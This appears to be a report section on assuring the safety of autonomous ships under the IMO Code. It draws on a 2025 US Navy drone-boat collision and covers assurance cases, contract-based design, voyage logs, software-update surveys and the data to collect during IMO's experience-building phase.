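In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous drone boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans of Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported that two American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes a black boat approaching at high speed while a grey one drifts.

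A few weeks before the collision, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention. This makes one known collision between drone boats and one capsizing, although accounts of the Navy's problems can suggest several collisions.

The causes are unconfirmed. One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both incidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Two other sources said the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The pause doesn't show that L3Harris's software caused either incident, and the company defended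 its product's safety. Jeans doesn't report whether the moving boat had detected the stopped one.

These were small, fast military craft, which the Code doesn't cover, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a cargo ship would collide. They do suggest precautions for trials. If one vessel stalls, the other test vessels should stop or keep clear until somebody knows why. A vessel under tow should have its propulsion physically disconnected, because a software command to stay still may not be enough. If the anonymous account is right, the problem was between systems from different suppliers, and testing each system alone would probably miss a problem of that kind.

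### Turning the results into an argument

Before the ship's initial survey, the applicant must complete the tests and link the results to the plan. For final approval, the applicant submits a summary of why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one. The applicant should also propose the surveys and operating restrictions the ship will need in service.

An assurance case can hold all this together as a chain of claims, arguments and evidence, like the earlier one for detecting kayaks. For the ship that lost propulsion offshore, part of the case might be:

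- **Claim:** the ship can anchor before it drifts ashore.
- **Argument:** it detects the loss of propulsion, still has enough battery power to release the anchor when it reaches shallow water, and the anchor holds there.
- **Evidence:** simulated engine failures, an anchor release after three hours on battery power, and six anchoring trials along the route.

Laying out the case like this makes gaps easier to find. For instance, if all six anchoring trials took place in calm weather, they don't show that the anchor will hold in an onshore gale, when the ship would need it most.

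*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) builds an assurance case for a ferry, concentrating on how it avoids collisions during the crossing. In contract-based design, each part of the system has a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the other parts. For example, a detector might guarantee to find a kayak at 620 metres if visibility is above 5 kilometres, and a planner might guarantee to avoid the kayak if it receives the detection by the time the kayak is 620 metres away. The two contracts seem compatible, but if the message takes 3 seconds to arrive, a ship at 12 knots has moved 19 metres closer and the planner's assumption is false.

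Glomsrud and colleagues discuss using simulation to check that the parts comply with their contracts. Contracts should also make updates easier, because a new detector that meets the old contract may not require a new analysis of the planner. But they cover only the connections that somebody thought of, so the failure of a shared power supply can disable both the detector and the planner without appearing in either contract.

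The main criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because the author begins with the claim that the ship is safe and looks for evidence to support it. Suppose an honest team investigates every failed simulation and discards those it traces to simulator errors. If it doesn't also investigate the passes, it will miss the errors that made a dangerous ship look safe.

This is a good reason to change how people write and review assurance cases, but not to abandon them, since an applicant who submits test reports without an assurance case can be just as biased. An independent team should try to disprove each important claim, and the case should include the tests that failed. The Administration can also ask the applicant to record before testing which result would make it withdraw a claim.

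### Thirty days of logs and a yearly survey

Once the ship is in service, its logs can show whether the assumptions behind its approval were correct. The logs should include the ship's automated decisions, and the ship needs a way to protect the data during an accident. The SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, apply to every ship under the Code.

The minimum storage period of 30 days is long enough for investigating an accident noticed immediately, but too short to reveal slow trends. Annual surveys cover the operational records of autonomous and remotely operated systems, but a company that keeps records only for the minimum period can show the surveyor just one month out of twelve.

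Keeping all the recorded data would be expensive. Ten cameras that each record 5 megabits a second produce about 540 gigabytes a day, or nearly 200 terabytes a year. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small summary of every encounter for the life of the ship, along with full recordings of near misses, takeovers and fallback states, and random samples of ordinary sailing that can be searched for kayaks the system failed to detect.

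The company should compare the logs with the numbers in its assurance case. If a fleet of ten ships is expected to have a total of five navigation failures every three months, chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about one in 180 such periods. Twelve failures are therefore a strong reason to investigate, even if the operators caught every one.

Incident reporting has to start with the people who operate the ship. The Code makes logged data available to the Administration and accident investigators on request, but they can't request data about an event they haven't heard of. The company's safety management system should therefore define which events its staff must report. A remote operator who prevents a collision at the last moment has good evidence of a navigation failure, and should be able to report it without being blamed for intervening late.

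### When an update reopens the approval

The Code calls for an additional survey when an autonomous or remotely operated function undergoes a major repair or modification. IMO's examples include updates that may affect the compatibility, security and stability of any software system. A retrained detector could be compatible, secure and stable and still miss more kayaks than the old one. The examples aren't a complete list, so an Administration can and should also require a survey when an update changes how the ship detects or avoids obstacles.

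The Code also calls for reviewing the concept of operations after any software change, which can reopen part of the risk assessment. It matters a lot who decides whether a change is "major", because the company saves time and money by calling it minor. The two sides should agree on categories of update before the ship enters service.

Frequent updates make the statistical problem worse. If 200 ships receive new software every month, each version accumulates fewer than 17 ship-years. Even if no ship collides, the upper limit on that version's collision rate is 0.18 per ship-year, 180 times the target. But delaying updates isn't always safer, because it can leave a known security hole or navigation fault on all 200 ships.

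The company can test an update by running the new version alongside the old one, with only the old one steering. The 200 ships have about 33,000 encounters a month. If the versions choose different actions in 1 encounter in 500, engineers have about 67 cases a month to examine. They can then install the update on a few ships before the rest. The comparison can't show how other vessels would have responded to the new version's choices, and it won't reveal a mistake that both versions make. The company should therefore also test the new version in every situation that caused a failure in earlier tests or service.

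### What the experience-building phase should collect

IMO's road map for the experience-building phase includes a common template for data, a shared repository, four summary reports and a comprehensive report. Japan proposed a standard feedback form with three categories, and the Republic of Korea proposed a three-stage framework similar to the one for IMO's ballast water rules. One Sea, an industry association, wanted standardised data and strict deadlines. Some delegations warned against making the reporting too burdensome.

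The template should start with exposure, meaning hours under way and the number of encounters in each part of the voyage. Without it, nobody can tell whether a ship with twelve failures is less reliable than one with three. Each record should also include the software version, the weather, who or what was in control, and how long any takeover or link outage lasted.

Designers define degraded and fallback states differently, so the shared data should also include physical events that mean the same thing on every ship, such as passing within 500 metres of another vessel at sea or losing propulsion for more than a minute.

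Suppose 50 ships report for three years, giving 150 ship-years of data. Even if there were no serious collisions, the data would show only that they happen less than once in 50 ship-years. But if each ship has 2,000 encounters a year, the data would cover 300,000 encounters. If navigation fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, that is about 300 failures, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 11 percent. A reporting template that covered only accidents would therefore leave out most of the useful information from these ships.
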